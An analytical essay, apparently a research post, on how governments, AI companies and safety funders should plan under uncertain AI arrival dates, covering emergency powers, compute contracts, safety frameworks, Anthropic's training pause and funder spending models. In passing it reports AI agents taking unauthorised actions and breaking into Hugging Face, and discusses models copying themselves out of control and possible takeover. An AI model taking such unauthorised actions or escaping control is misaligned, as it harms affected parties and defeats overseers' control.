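| Group | Measure | If AI comes early | If AI comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth having on any timeline | Government staff who can test AI models | Useful if they are already in post | Useful, and their skills carry over |
| | Incident reporting by AI companies | Gives some warning | Builds up years of evidence |
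| | Protecting AI models from theft | Protects the models that matter | Today's models will be obsolete, but the security methods will still help |
| Prepare and hold ready | Emergency powers over AI development | Officials can act at once | Little cost unless a government misuses them |
| | Plans and funding rules for mass unemployment | Ready sooner, though perhaps overwhelmed | Time to improve them |
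| Pays mainly if AI is early | Ban on selling advanced chips to China | Preserves a lead | May strengthen a rival |
| | Strict rules written for today's models | May prevent a disaster | Burden on companies, and soon out of date |
| Pays mainly if AI is late | Training a new generation of specialists | Most won't have finished | Large benefits |
| | Waiting to see how jobs change | Help arrives too late | Avoids wasted spending |

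The first group is the easiest to agree on, so it deserves the most suspicion. Nobody will regret a measure that is useful on any timeline, but it may not be enough. Apart from safety standards for high-risk uses, the federation's six options mainly improve what officials know and how well they coordinate. None of them gives a government the power to stop a company from training a dangerous model. A government could adopt all six, learn in 2027 that a model was dangerous, and have no legal way to act.

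Suppose a testing team is worth 10 whenever AI comes, while an emergency power to halt training is worth 60 if AI comes early and −5 if it comes late, because somebody may misuse it. The power is the better choice if the chance of early arrival is above 23%, though it is the only one of the two that could do more harm than good. In practice a government would want both, since the power is dangerous if officials don't have a testing team to tell them which models are risky. It would be a mistake to create only the testing team because it is the more popular measure.

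Many of these measures also take too long to be useful on the earliest timelines. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready if AGI arrives by 2029. Before calling a measure robust, a government should ask what it would have working by the end of 2027 if it started today. Ten testers borrowed from universities and companies might be working by then, but a new agency with its own building probably wouldn't be.

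### Powers in reserve and expiry dates

The export controls show the effects of granting legal authority before it is needed. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, four years before officials used it to restrict AI chips. It lets the Commerce Department change the rules without the usual notice and public comment, so the January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. The act shortened the lead time by years, but it also made it easy for each administration to reverse the last one's policy. A similar law for AI development could let the government act quickly at first but require Congress to approve any extension beyond, say, six months.

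Sunset clauses, which end a measure on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, make it easier to accept a policy that suits only early arrival, but the measure may expire before it is needed. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, a power that expired in January 2029 would have only a 28% chance of still being in force at arrival, and one that expired in January 2033 would have a 63% chance. On Ord's forecast, even a power that lasted until 2037 would probably expire too soon.

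A clause with only a fixed date also can't adjust to new evidence. In November 2025 the government suspended an export rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). METR happened to publish its report four days before that date, but nobody could have known this when the date was set. For chip controls, a better clause would require a review every two years, or sooner if Chinese chips came within a stated distance of Nvidia's. It would also require officials to state which arrival dates they were assuming when they renewed the policy.

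An expiry date in the middle of a presidential term would also help. A power that ended in January 2033 would lapse just as a new president took office, before the new administration had staff who understood what it was for.

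## How should AI companies act on their own forecasts?

AI companies have more influence than funders or governments over when transformative AI arrives. If OpenAI or Anthropic spends more on research because it expects transformative AI in 2028, it makes that date more likely, and rivals may respond by spending more too.

AI companies also see evidence that outsiders can't, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Despite this advantage, Todd found their leaders' forecasts slightly too optimistic, and forecasting an early date probably helps a company raise money.

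### How a forecast can bring its own date closer

Suppose a company thinks transformative AI is 24 months away at the current pace. It buys more computing power, which makes its progress 20% faster and cuts the wait to 20 months. Its rivals do the same, the whole field moves 40% faster, and the wait falls to about 17 months. The forecast is now about seven months earlier, though nobody has learned anything about how hard the problem is. An outsider who treats the new date as fresh evidence is partly seeing the company's reaction to its earlier forecast.

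Expecting AI early gives a company more reason to race. A three-month lead in 2026 could decide who builds powerful AI first in 2027, but it is almost no guide to who will be ahead in 2040. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects stopping in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He describes his strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He says this works better for the company in the lead, but accepts that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's example draws its rivals into the race to build powerful AI as well as the Race to the Top, and that a company could set a good example from second place.

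A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) uses rough numbers to explain why a company might stay in the race. If a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it builds the technology quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, then by its own estimate, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But the rival may believe the same about itself, and they can't both be right. If both race and their haste lowers the chance of a good outcome to 50% whoever wins, the world is worse off than if either had let the other go first.

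Some evidence suggests that AI companies have rushed their safety work. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, from 2025, noted that predictions of imminent AGI coincided with an apparent rise in corner-cutting. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI's safety testing had shrunk from months to days, and Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report on its flagship model. Commercial competition could have caused this even without the forecasts.

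The same forecast can also be a reason to slow down. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that companies should slow down because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Their reason was that companies might be close to automating AI research, and they said that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

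People who favor racing and people who favor slowing down can therefore agree about the date. They disagree about how much safer one company is than another, how far extra time would reduce the risk, and whether rivals would slow down as well.

### Computing power ordered years ahead

AI companies have to order computing power long before they know how much they will need, because data centres take years to build. Their contracts commit them to purchases based on a forecast of demand, which is related to an AI timeline but different from it. AI could bring in a lot of revenue without transforming civilisation, or become very capable before customers learn to use it.

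In mid-November, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) put OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion, counting the maximum value where a contract has a cap. About two thirds of Anthropic's total, $441.7 billion, is non-cancellable, including minimum spending it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the computers. Except for some undelivered parts of the Microsoft deal, Anthropic can leave those three deals only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. OpenAI has published no comparable filing, so outsiders don't know how much of its total it could cancel.

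Other totals differ because people count different things. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure for Anthropic, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Plans also change quickly. According to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on computing, and a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion.

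A company that buys computing power based on its forecast can lose money if demand comes late. Suppose it expects revenue of 100 next year, doubling every year after that, and orders computing power that will cost 60% of expected revenue. If demand comes a year late, revenue is only 50 and the company loses 10. If it has ordered three years ahead, it loses another 20 in the second year and 40 in the third, even though demand is growing as fast as it forecast. If it ordered half as much, it would make 20 in the first year whether demand came on time or a year late, because it could serve only enough customers to earn 50.

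| Next year's result | Demand comes on time | Demand comes a year late |
|---|---|---|
| Order for demand on time | 40 | −10 |
| Order half as much | 20 | 20 |

The bigger order is better only if the company is more than 60% sure that demand will come on time. If customers it couldn't serve would go to a rival for good, at a further loss of 20, the break-even probability falls to 43%. Fear of losing customers to rivals therefore pushes companies to make bigger commitments on less certain forecasts.

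Patel's interview with Amodei, *We are near the end of the exponential*, took up whether Anthropic buys too little computing power given Amodei's timelines. A company can expect AI to arrive early and still be right to order less computing power than that forecast implies, because a surplus could bankrupt it, while a shortage would only slow its growth.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion in hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. But that money would cover only about 30% of its non-cancellable commitments, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. Suppliers such as Oracle share the risk. OpenAI accounts for all of the roughly $300 billion in Oracle's contracts on AIStockWire's list. Oracle says the contract is fully funded after it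 raised $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*), but that money pays for the buildings, and Oracle still needs OpenAI to pay for using them.

These contracts also make it harder to slow down. A company that stops training or holds back a product still owes the minimum payments, so its managers will be under the most pressure to release a model when demand is weak. They can reduce the pressure by signing shorter contracts or paying extra for the right to cancel, and by making sure they can use the same machines for safety research if they pause.

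### Safety frameworks as adaptive plans

The leading AI companies have written safety frameworks that specify the protections a model needs once it can do certain dangerous things. These are adaptive plans in which tests of the model's abilities are the signposts, capability thresholds are the triggers, and safeguards are the prepared actions. Anthropic calls its tiers of protection AI Safety Levels, OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The plans don't mention dates, so a company could in principle follow one without a view on timelines.

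Anthropic's framework has worked this way at least once. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* describes how a new Claude model led the company to apply its third level of safeguards in 2025. The safeguards overlap, so one may stop a threat that gets past another, and they include extra AI systems that screen what users ask.

But the companies write, test and revise these plans themselves. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that the third version of Anthropic's framework has no step that must block an unsafe release, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise not to release potentially unsafe models. Anthropic also dropped the arrangements to ensure it could pause if needed. It justified the change by pointing to the case where one developer pauses and the others carry on. That is a real problem, but the change removed the part of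 the plan that would have cost Anthropic most.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) finds that the frameworks are strong at controlling decisions inside one company but weak when several organisations have to act together. They have no triggers or agreed responses for events such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of biology laboratories. Anthropic's proposals also let a company lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without those safeguards. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could release all the others from their commitments.

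Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives, since the company that slows down bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Vague commitments also leave managers more freedom and bargaining power. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest another reason. When players don't know where a catastrophic threshold lies, they contribute too little to stay clear of it, even if they all want to avoid it, because each expects the others to hold back. AI companies that disagree about when AI will become dangerous are in much the same position.

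Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. An authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and what they would spend. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they didn't act. Nobody has tried this for AI, and companies would probably resist the bond. Even without the bond, a company might be more willing to slow down if it could read in advance what its rivals had promised to do.

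In summer 2026, Anthropic paused some training and some cybersecurity tests after its agents had taken unauthorised actions, and OpenAI also paused some model work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' letter for the pauses. Either way, the companies paused after something had gone wrong, and a good trigger would have made them pause earlier.

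### What Anthropic announced in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. He said it could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

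Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch attempts to use a model for harm. This pause has no end date. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

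Anthropic also reassigned staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these steps would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these medians:

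| Measure | Delay to dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5 to 5 months for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |

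A six-week delay to pretraining sets Anthropic back by only a few days because its other research continues. Its staff can keep finding better algorithms and improving existing models, and when pretraining starts in January it will benefit from what they have learned. A waiting period, by contrast, slows the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. Each new model starts helping later, and the delays add up over several generations.

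The estimates are uncertain. Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low, and the speed-up that METR reported had looked very unlikely under the group's model. But even if the true effect of the training delay were ten times the estimate, it would be less than a month.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland probably can't both be right about research progress, because giving up progress is also how Anthropic delays the danger. If the delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, it gives up little in the race, though holding back products could still cost it sales. Investors didn't seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

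### What a short pause buys

Even a few days can be useful if a company has a specific job to finish first. A thief who copies a model's weights can keep them for good, so it makes sense to improve security before training a model worth stealing. Six weeks might be enough for that, but not for developing a safeguard that takes 18 months. The release pause is an example of starting too late, because Anthropic had the models before it had good enough filters.

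Moving staff to safety work probably achieves more than the delay. Suppose Anthropic had 200 people working on safety (an invented figure). If the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, those people gain between one and two person-years in total. Moving another 100 colleagues to safety adds 100 person-years in a year, less the time they need to learn the new work. Those colleagues also stop making models more capable.

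A short pause also gives a company practice that will make a longer one easier to impose, which is partly why Lifland values the 14-day wait. Because Anthropic can end the pause at any time, it doesn't need to be very confident in its forecast to start one. The inaction band is much narrower for a six-week delay than for a decision to stop building frontier models.

But outsiders can't easily tell whether the pause is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent this time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the pause were a sham. In June, Anthropic said that a general pause would need a credible way for the leading companies to show they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself.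 Critics aren’t convinced*. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic, including METR, could provide that evidence if the company let them publish what they saw. It would also help to state in advance what the security and alignment work has to achieve before training resumes, because being "satisfied" with the work is a weak condition, especially for a company with rivals a few months behind.

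Amodei and Lifland disagree about what should come next. Amodei prefers rules that block the training or release of a model until its safeguards match its abilities, because such rules reward companies for making safer technology. Lifland's AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Lifland notes that disputes over whether a model is safe enough are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. A limit on computing power would still work during these disputes.

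### Stopping alone

In autumn 2026 a dispute began over SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, argued against it in *Against SURA*. He still supports a global pause, according to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him saying that his second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

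His fallback is "Plan C", which Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, the safety-minded companies build as big a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they stop, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up. On this view, a company that pauses today uses up time that would be more useful later, when it could study the dangerous model itself.

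Buterin objects that in practice this is the same as racing. He describes two schools of thought. If AI turns out to be a revolution on the scale of the internet or industrialisation, he thinks the natural response is to share it widely and not let a few companies in one country control it. If superintelligence able to destroy the world could be less than three years away, he thinks it is natural to ask why the people who believe this are still building it. In both cases, he thinks a small group's trust in itself is not a good reason for it to race ahead.

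Plan C also requires the companies to recognise the critical moment. The AI Futures Project's November dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher were spread over more than a year, several times as long as any American company's lead over its American rivals. The companies would have to rely on tests of what their models can do, and METR finds those abilities increasingly hard to measure. For people who expect superintelligence in 2027, the critical moment may be only months away, so Plan C is nearly the same as stopping now. The two differ most for people who expect it around 2030. If it comes in 2040, today's lead will probably have disappeared long before anyone could use it.

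Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In a better version, a company stops training more capable models on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals don't follow. Suppose the chance of things going well is 80% if the company leads, 60% if a rival does (both the commenter's figures), and 90% if everyone pauses. Stopping for good is then worthwhile only if the chance that rivals will follow is above two thirds. If the company can resume after a few months, and a failed pause lowers the chance of things going well by only two percentage points, the chance that rivals will follow only needs to be above one in six.

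A rival would be less likely to join a short pause because it could wait for the pause to end. Alexander proposes instead that companies promise to pause if others do, but Irving doubts that such a promise would be any easier to obtain, because a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped.

Lifland wants to go further than Anthropic and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, so even if every American company stopped together, their lead would run out long before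 then unless China agreed to slow down too.

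## How should safety funders and researchers divide their effort over time?

AI safety funders and researchers have much less influence than AI companies over when advanced AI arrives, but a new forecast puts similar pressure on them. Funders must decide how much to spend this year and how much to invest for later, and researchers must decide whether to finish long projects or drop them for work that could help within months.

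### How fast to spend

Money that a funder saves earns a return, so it will pay for more work later. Saving also lets the funder spread its grants over more years, which helps because the best few projects in any year do much more good than the rest. But AI may arrive before the funder spends its savings, and then it will be too late to use them to prepare.

Suppose each year's spending adds its square root to a stock of research, which helps if it exists when AI arrives. AI has the same chance, *h*, of arriving each year, and savings grow at a rate *r*. To have the most research on average when AI arrives, the funder should spend the same share of its remaining money every year:

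share = 1 − (1 − *h*)²(1 + *r*).

If the answer is zero or less, the funder should save everything for now.

| Yearly chance that AI arrives | Savings earn 5% | Savings earn 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (Ord's 1 in 5 within five years) | 3% | 0% |
| 11% (the 45% average of Kokotajlo and Erdil) | 17% | 13% |
| 29% (even odds within two years) | 47% | 45% |

The return on savings decides the matter if AI is probably far off, and hardly matters if it is close.

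Michael Dickens built a fuller model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In the model, a group of donors decides once a decade what share of its capital to spend on safety research, without knowing how much research is enough or when AI will come. If they have funded enough research by the time AI arrives, everyone survives and they can spend the rest on other good things. If not, everyone dies. With a median arrival date of about 2050, the best plan never spends more than about 3% of the capital a year. With a median a century away, it spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median only ten years away, it spends 5% a year for the first decade, and 1% to 2% after that if AI still hasn't arrived.

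Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, came out in favour of much faster spending. Their funder can buy research or influence, meaning some control over how others develop AI. Influence fades, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and gets more expensive as more people compete for it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts achieve little, later ones a lot, and the last ones little again. These are the average shares of capital that the best plan spends each year from 2022 to 2030:

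| Median arrival date | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

If safety is hard, the best plan has the fastest spending of the three when AI is near and the slowest when it is far off, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with time can let its savings grow until they are large enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AI is near, the funder has to get there with the money it already has.

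### Why the two models disagree

Cook and Corlouer published about eight years before 2030, so their top row is roughly comparable with Dickens's ten-year case. They recommend 25% to 35% a year, while Dickens recommends 5%.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the two models value leftover money. In Dickens's model, donors value it by its logarithm. If they have $100 million and the chance of survival is 60%, another $10 million grant is worth making only if it raises that chance by more than about 1.4 percentage points, with wealth measured in millions. Cook and Corlouer's funder gets nothing from unspent money, so it would make the grant for any increase, unless it had a better use for the money later. An earlier draft of Dickens's model also gave leftover money no value, and donors in that version spent a much larger share of their money each decade, and in some conditions all of it.

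In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder also has reason to spend sooner because influence gets more expensive every year. Donors in Dickens's model buy only research, which keeps its value.

For a funder that exists only to prevent an AI catastrophe, Cook and Corlouer seem closer to right. A foundation that also pays for malaria nets has a good use for its money whatever happens, so it should lean towards Dickens's conclusion. Neither model covers a median timeline of one or two years, as the shortest forecasts now imply.

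I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages. Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 inputs, and Cook estimated each after at least five minutes' thought, "sometimes no more". They estimated that the effective altruism community had about $32 billion, but $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after they published. Neither model allows for a sudden loss of capital. That risk is another reason to spend sooner, and it applies to any funder whose wealth is in AI shares.

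The models are more useful for estimating the loss from spending at the wrong rate. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, found that a funder that went from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones would gain 40% by changing its schedule, while a funder that moved the other way would gain 20%. So the slow schedule loses about 29% of what is attainable if AI comes early, and the fast one loses about 17% if it doesn't. If the best attainable result is about equally good in both cases, the fast schedule is better when the short timeline is more than about 37% likely.

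A funder can also keep money in reserve for the period just before AI arrives. Cook and Corlouer modeled a funder that learns the arrival date in advance. Being able to spend 10% of its money in the last six months improved the result by 36%, and being able to spend 20% in the last year improved it by 56%. Real warnings are much less clear. The closest example so far is METR's November report, and forecasters still disagree about it.

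Dickens, replying to a comment, also applied the model to people instead of money, treating recruitment as an investment that returns 20% a year. With a median timeline of 2050, the best plan was to only recruit and train until then. For shorter timelines, under the formula above and with the same 20% growth, a community should put about 5% of its effort into direct work if AI has an 11% chance of arriving each year, and about 40% if the chance is 29%. These figures understate the share that should go to direct work, because the formula treats people like money that is gone once spent, while a researcher who works on safety this year can still do so next year.

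### What funders are doing in 2026

In 2022 Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community spent no more than 3% of its capital a year. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for 2026, but grants have become large. TNW reports that METR runs on a $36 million grant. That is about a seventh of everything Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave to reduce AI risk between 2015 and 2022.

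But funders' wealth has grown too. AI wealth might add $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would be $4 billion a year, as much as Cook and Corlouer thought was committed to the field in total. Funders could spend far more than in 2022 and still spend a smaller share of their wealth.

Funders may also have trouble spending their money well. Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% to that year's progress, so ten times the money would buy about twice the progress. One commenter on Dickens's essay guessed that Open Philanthropy set its spending rate based on whether it could find good projects, not on its timelines. Dickens granted that this could make the best spending rate irrelevant for a while, but thought it more likely than not that the community was spending too slowly. A funder that knows it should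 spend 20% of its money each year but can find good projects for only 5% has a strong reason to hire more grantmakers.

### The call to pivot

Both models treat the arrival date as fixed. Cook and Corlouer expected that safety funders could do very little to delay AI, especially if it was close. Jurkovic's advice, published on 13 November 2026, depends on the opposite view.

Jurkovic's median forecast for superintelligence is now perhaps early 2028. He therefore thinks that if the leading company fails to solve alignment in time, there is a substantial chance that only pausing or greatly slowing AI development within 6 to 12 months could avoid catastrophe. Most non-technical people in AI safety are doing work that is unlikely to have an effect that soon. He wants them to press AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, or to lobby California for a law or an executive order.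 A third option, lobbying the federal government, depends on an incident in the next six months about ten times as severe as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The advice for technical researchers is milder. Outside evaluators should measure AI progress and how companies use their computing power, because a pause would require those measurements. Some people should keep working on alignment and control in case no pause comes. In a later comment, Jurkovic accepted that other work is very valuable if it produces results very soon.

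According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that regulating AI too little would be vastly worse than regulating it too much, and that a society that stopped AI development would probably remember to restart it. If she is right, a clumsy campaign that wins a badly designed pause would still be a success.

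### What pivoting costs

The four switching costs vary widely among the people Jurkovic is addressing. Learning to lobby is the most obvious one. Sneha Revanur, whose group Encode helped pass AI safety laws in California and New York, described roughly six years of advocacy to 80,000 Hours. A newcomer who needs four months to become useful uses up a third to two thirds of the window. Joining an existing campaign is quicker than starting one, and Jurkovic tells people to talk to the campaigns' leaders first.

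Jurkovic also suggests that people who don't want to live in San Francisco or Washington treat 2027 and 2028 there as a multi-year work trip. This limits the damage for someone whose employer will take them back, but does little for the founder of a three-person organisation that will probably close if one person leaves. Jurkovic admits that people willing to make such a move only once might do better to wait until they are more certain.

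Campaigning can also use up credibility or close off options for everyone else. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* warns that lawmakers may regulate AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, which could make it harder to pass rules that would prevent extinction. Telling governments how powerful a technology is may also make them race to build it. These risks seem larger for a hurried federal campaign than for talks with AI companies, whose staff already know the arguments.

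To apply the inaction band, suppose someone's current project is worth nothing if next year decides the outcome and 10 if it doesn't. Campaigning is worth 30 if next year is decisive and 3 if it isn't, and switching in either direction subtracts 2. The person should join the campaign if the chance of a decisive year is above 24%, and leave it if the chance is below 14%. If they can take a year's leave and come back to a project still worth 8, that 8 replaces the 3, and they should join above about 13%.

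Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. If a slowdown next year would make the difference in half of those futures, the chance that it would do so is about 24%, at the edge of the band. But if one more campaigner achieves 10 rather than 30, the threshold rises to 53%, and even people who share Jurkovic's forecast might do better to stay where they are. Each new campaigner will also achieve less as more people take his advice.

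### What would make Jurkovic right

Pivoting makes sense if next year's decisions settle what happens later. Jurkovic's own estimates give some reason to doubt that they do. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports an open letter in which Jurkovic gave roughly even odds that AI will destroy or disempower humanity by the end of 2030 without a deliberate slowdown. He gave a 5% to 20% chance that AI will have taken over or badly disrupted daily life by the end of 2027. At least three fifths of the risk he sees therefore falls in 2028 to 2030, when work that takes eighteen months could still help. He would presumably reply that a disaster in 2029 may already be unavoidable by the end of 2027. He also thinks pausing gets easier with practice, so small pauses now would make a large one possible later.

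He also has to be right that pressure works within a year. The companies look like the most promising target. Many of their employees want ways to control the pace, and Anthropic announced its six-week training delay 17 days after his post, though it isn't clear that campaigners contributed to it. But campaigners would need to win much more than that, such as long waiting periods at several companies.

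California is harder to judge. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI asked the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. So campaigners have allies in state politics, but these allies asked for voluntary action and may not have expected to pass a law in time. Companies could also leave California to escape a pause. Jurkovic thinks leaving would delay them by months, because they would lose staff and their Californian offices. That seems right for a company that moves in a hurry, but less likely for one with large offices elsewhere.

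It should be fairly clear by mid-2027 whether he was right. If two or more companies have accepted long waiting periods, or California has a serious bill, the people who moved will have chosen well. If Anthropic resumes training in January and nobody follows its example, the case for recruiting a second wave of people will be weak, even if forecast timelines are still short.

### Projects that take five years or more

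Jurkovic's advice is hardest on people whose work takes years. Ord estimated that a project taking 5 to 10 years remains a person's best option about half the time. He also estimated a 1 in 5 chance that AI would arrive too soon for a new book, which left the book with 80% of its expected value. He made both estimates before the November forecasts.

Direct work is worth more while few people are doing it, which adds a second discount on longer projects. In the Forethought essay, Ord thinks this effect sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. The table shows how much better than quick work a five-year project has to be to be worth choosing, with and without a doubling for this effect.

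| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value the project keeps | Must be better by a factor of | If quick work now counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 45% | 55% | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 70% | 30% | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Ord's "half the time" looks plausible in the first row, but in the last row it would hold only for unusual projects. Continuing a project is easier to justify than starting one, because less time remains. On the 45% forecast, an author two years from the end loses about 21% to the risk of being late, not 45%.

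The discount is smaller if AI can take up unfinished research, as Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. If a half-finished project keeps 30% of its value when AI arrives first, a five-year project on the 45% forecast keeps about 69% of its value in expectation, compared with 55% if unfinished work is worth nothing. If it keeps only 10%, as one critic of Nesov guessed, the expected value is about 60%.

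Researchers who are relying on future AI to speed up their work should plan their projects differently. One commenter on the post advised them to make a case that others find convincing, and to leave engineering-heavy parts until AI makes engineering easy. Another wanted them to work first on how to check an approach. It is worth starting now on data that take years to collect, because a clever AI can't collect them retroactively.

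It is less certain that independent researchers will have good enough AI. A defender of Nesov's view argued that they will if even one company sells access to a leading model. Others replied that companies might stop selling their best models once these became too dangerous. Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models is an early case. If the pause lasts, unfinished theory will be more useful to researchers inside the companies than to those outside.

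### Grants that can outlast a forecast

Funders decide whether many of these long projects continue when forecasts change. A funder that gives $100 million a year could set aside $20 million for work that needs five years or more, and promise not to touch that money when forecasts move. In the split-budget example, reserving a share of that size loses 8% of the attainable result when the chance of early arrival is 90%, but if the chance falls back to 30%, it cuts the loss from 35% to 8%. The promise reduces results most when the funder is surest that AI is close, which is also when its board will most want to break it.

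Staged grants, which fund a project a year or so at a time, make it cheaper to stop but also make good projects less likely to finish. If reviewers wrongly stop one sound project in ten at each review, a three-year project with two reviews has an 81% chance of reaching the end. Losing staff who can't plan beyond next year lowers that chance further. Stages suit work that produces something useful each year, such as tests of AI models. For a book or a new institution, a funder should probably commit the whole sum at the start or not fund it.

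A funder can also fix its review dates in advance. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine set such a date for a whole community, but couldn't say precisely what would count as the situation feeling basically the same. A funder should settle that before the date comes. Fixed dates can prevent many unnecessary changes of plan. Someone who checked Jurkovic's published median each December from 2024 to 2026 would have seen the end of 2027 every time, and missed the nine months when the median was two years later. That was partly luck, and yearly reviews also mean that news waits six months on average, which is far too long if the news is that AI may arrive in twelve. Emergency reviews could solve this, but only if the condition for calling one is strict, since well-known forecasters published large revisions in February, April and November 2026.

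Exit grants pay a team for some months after the funder decides to end its project, so that its members can write up their results and look for other jobs in the field. If the funder closes a tenth of its $100 million portfolio in a year and gives each project six months' money, it spends $5 million on work it no longer thinks is worth funding. That seems worth the cost, because the grants may keep people who would otherwise leave the field for good, and the write-ups make it easier for someone else, or an AI, to continue the work. Funders may also close bad projects sooner if they can treat the teams decently.

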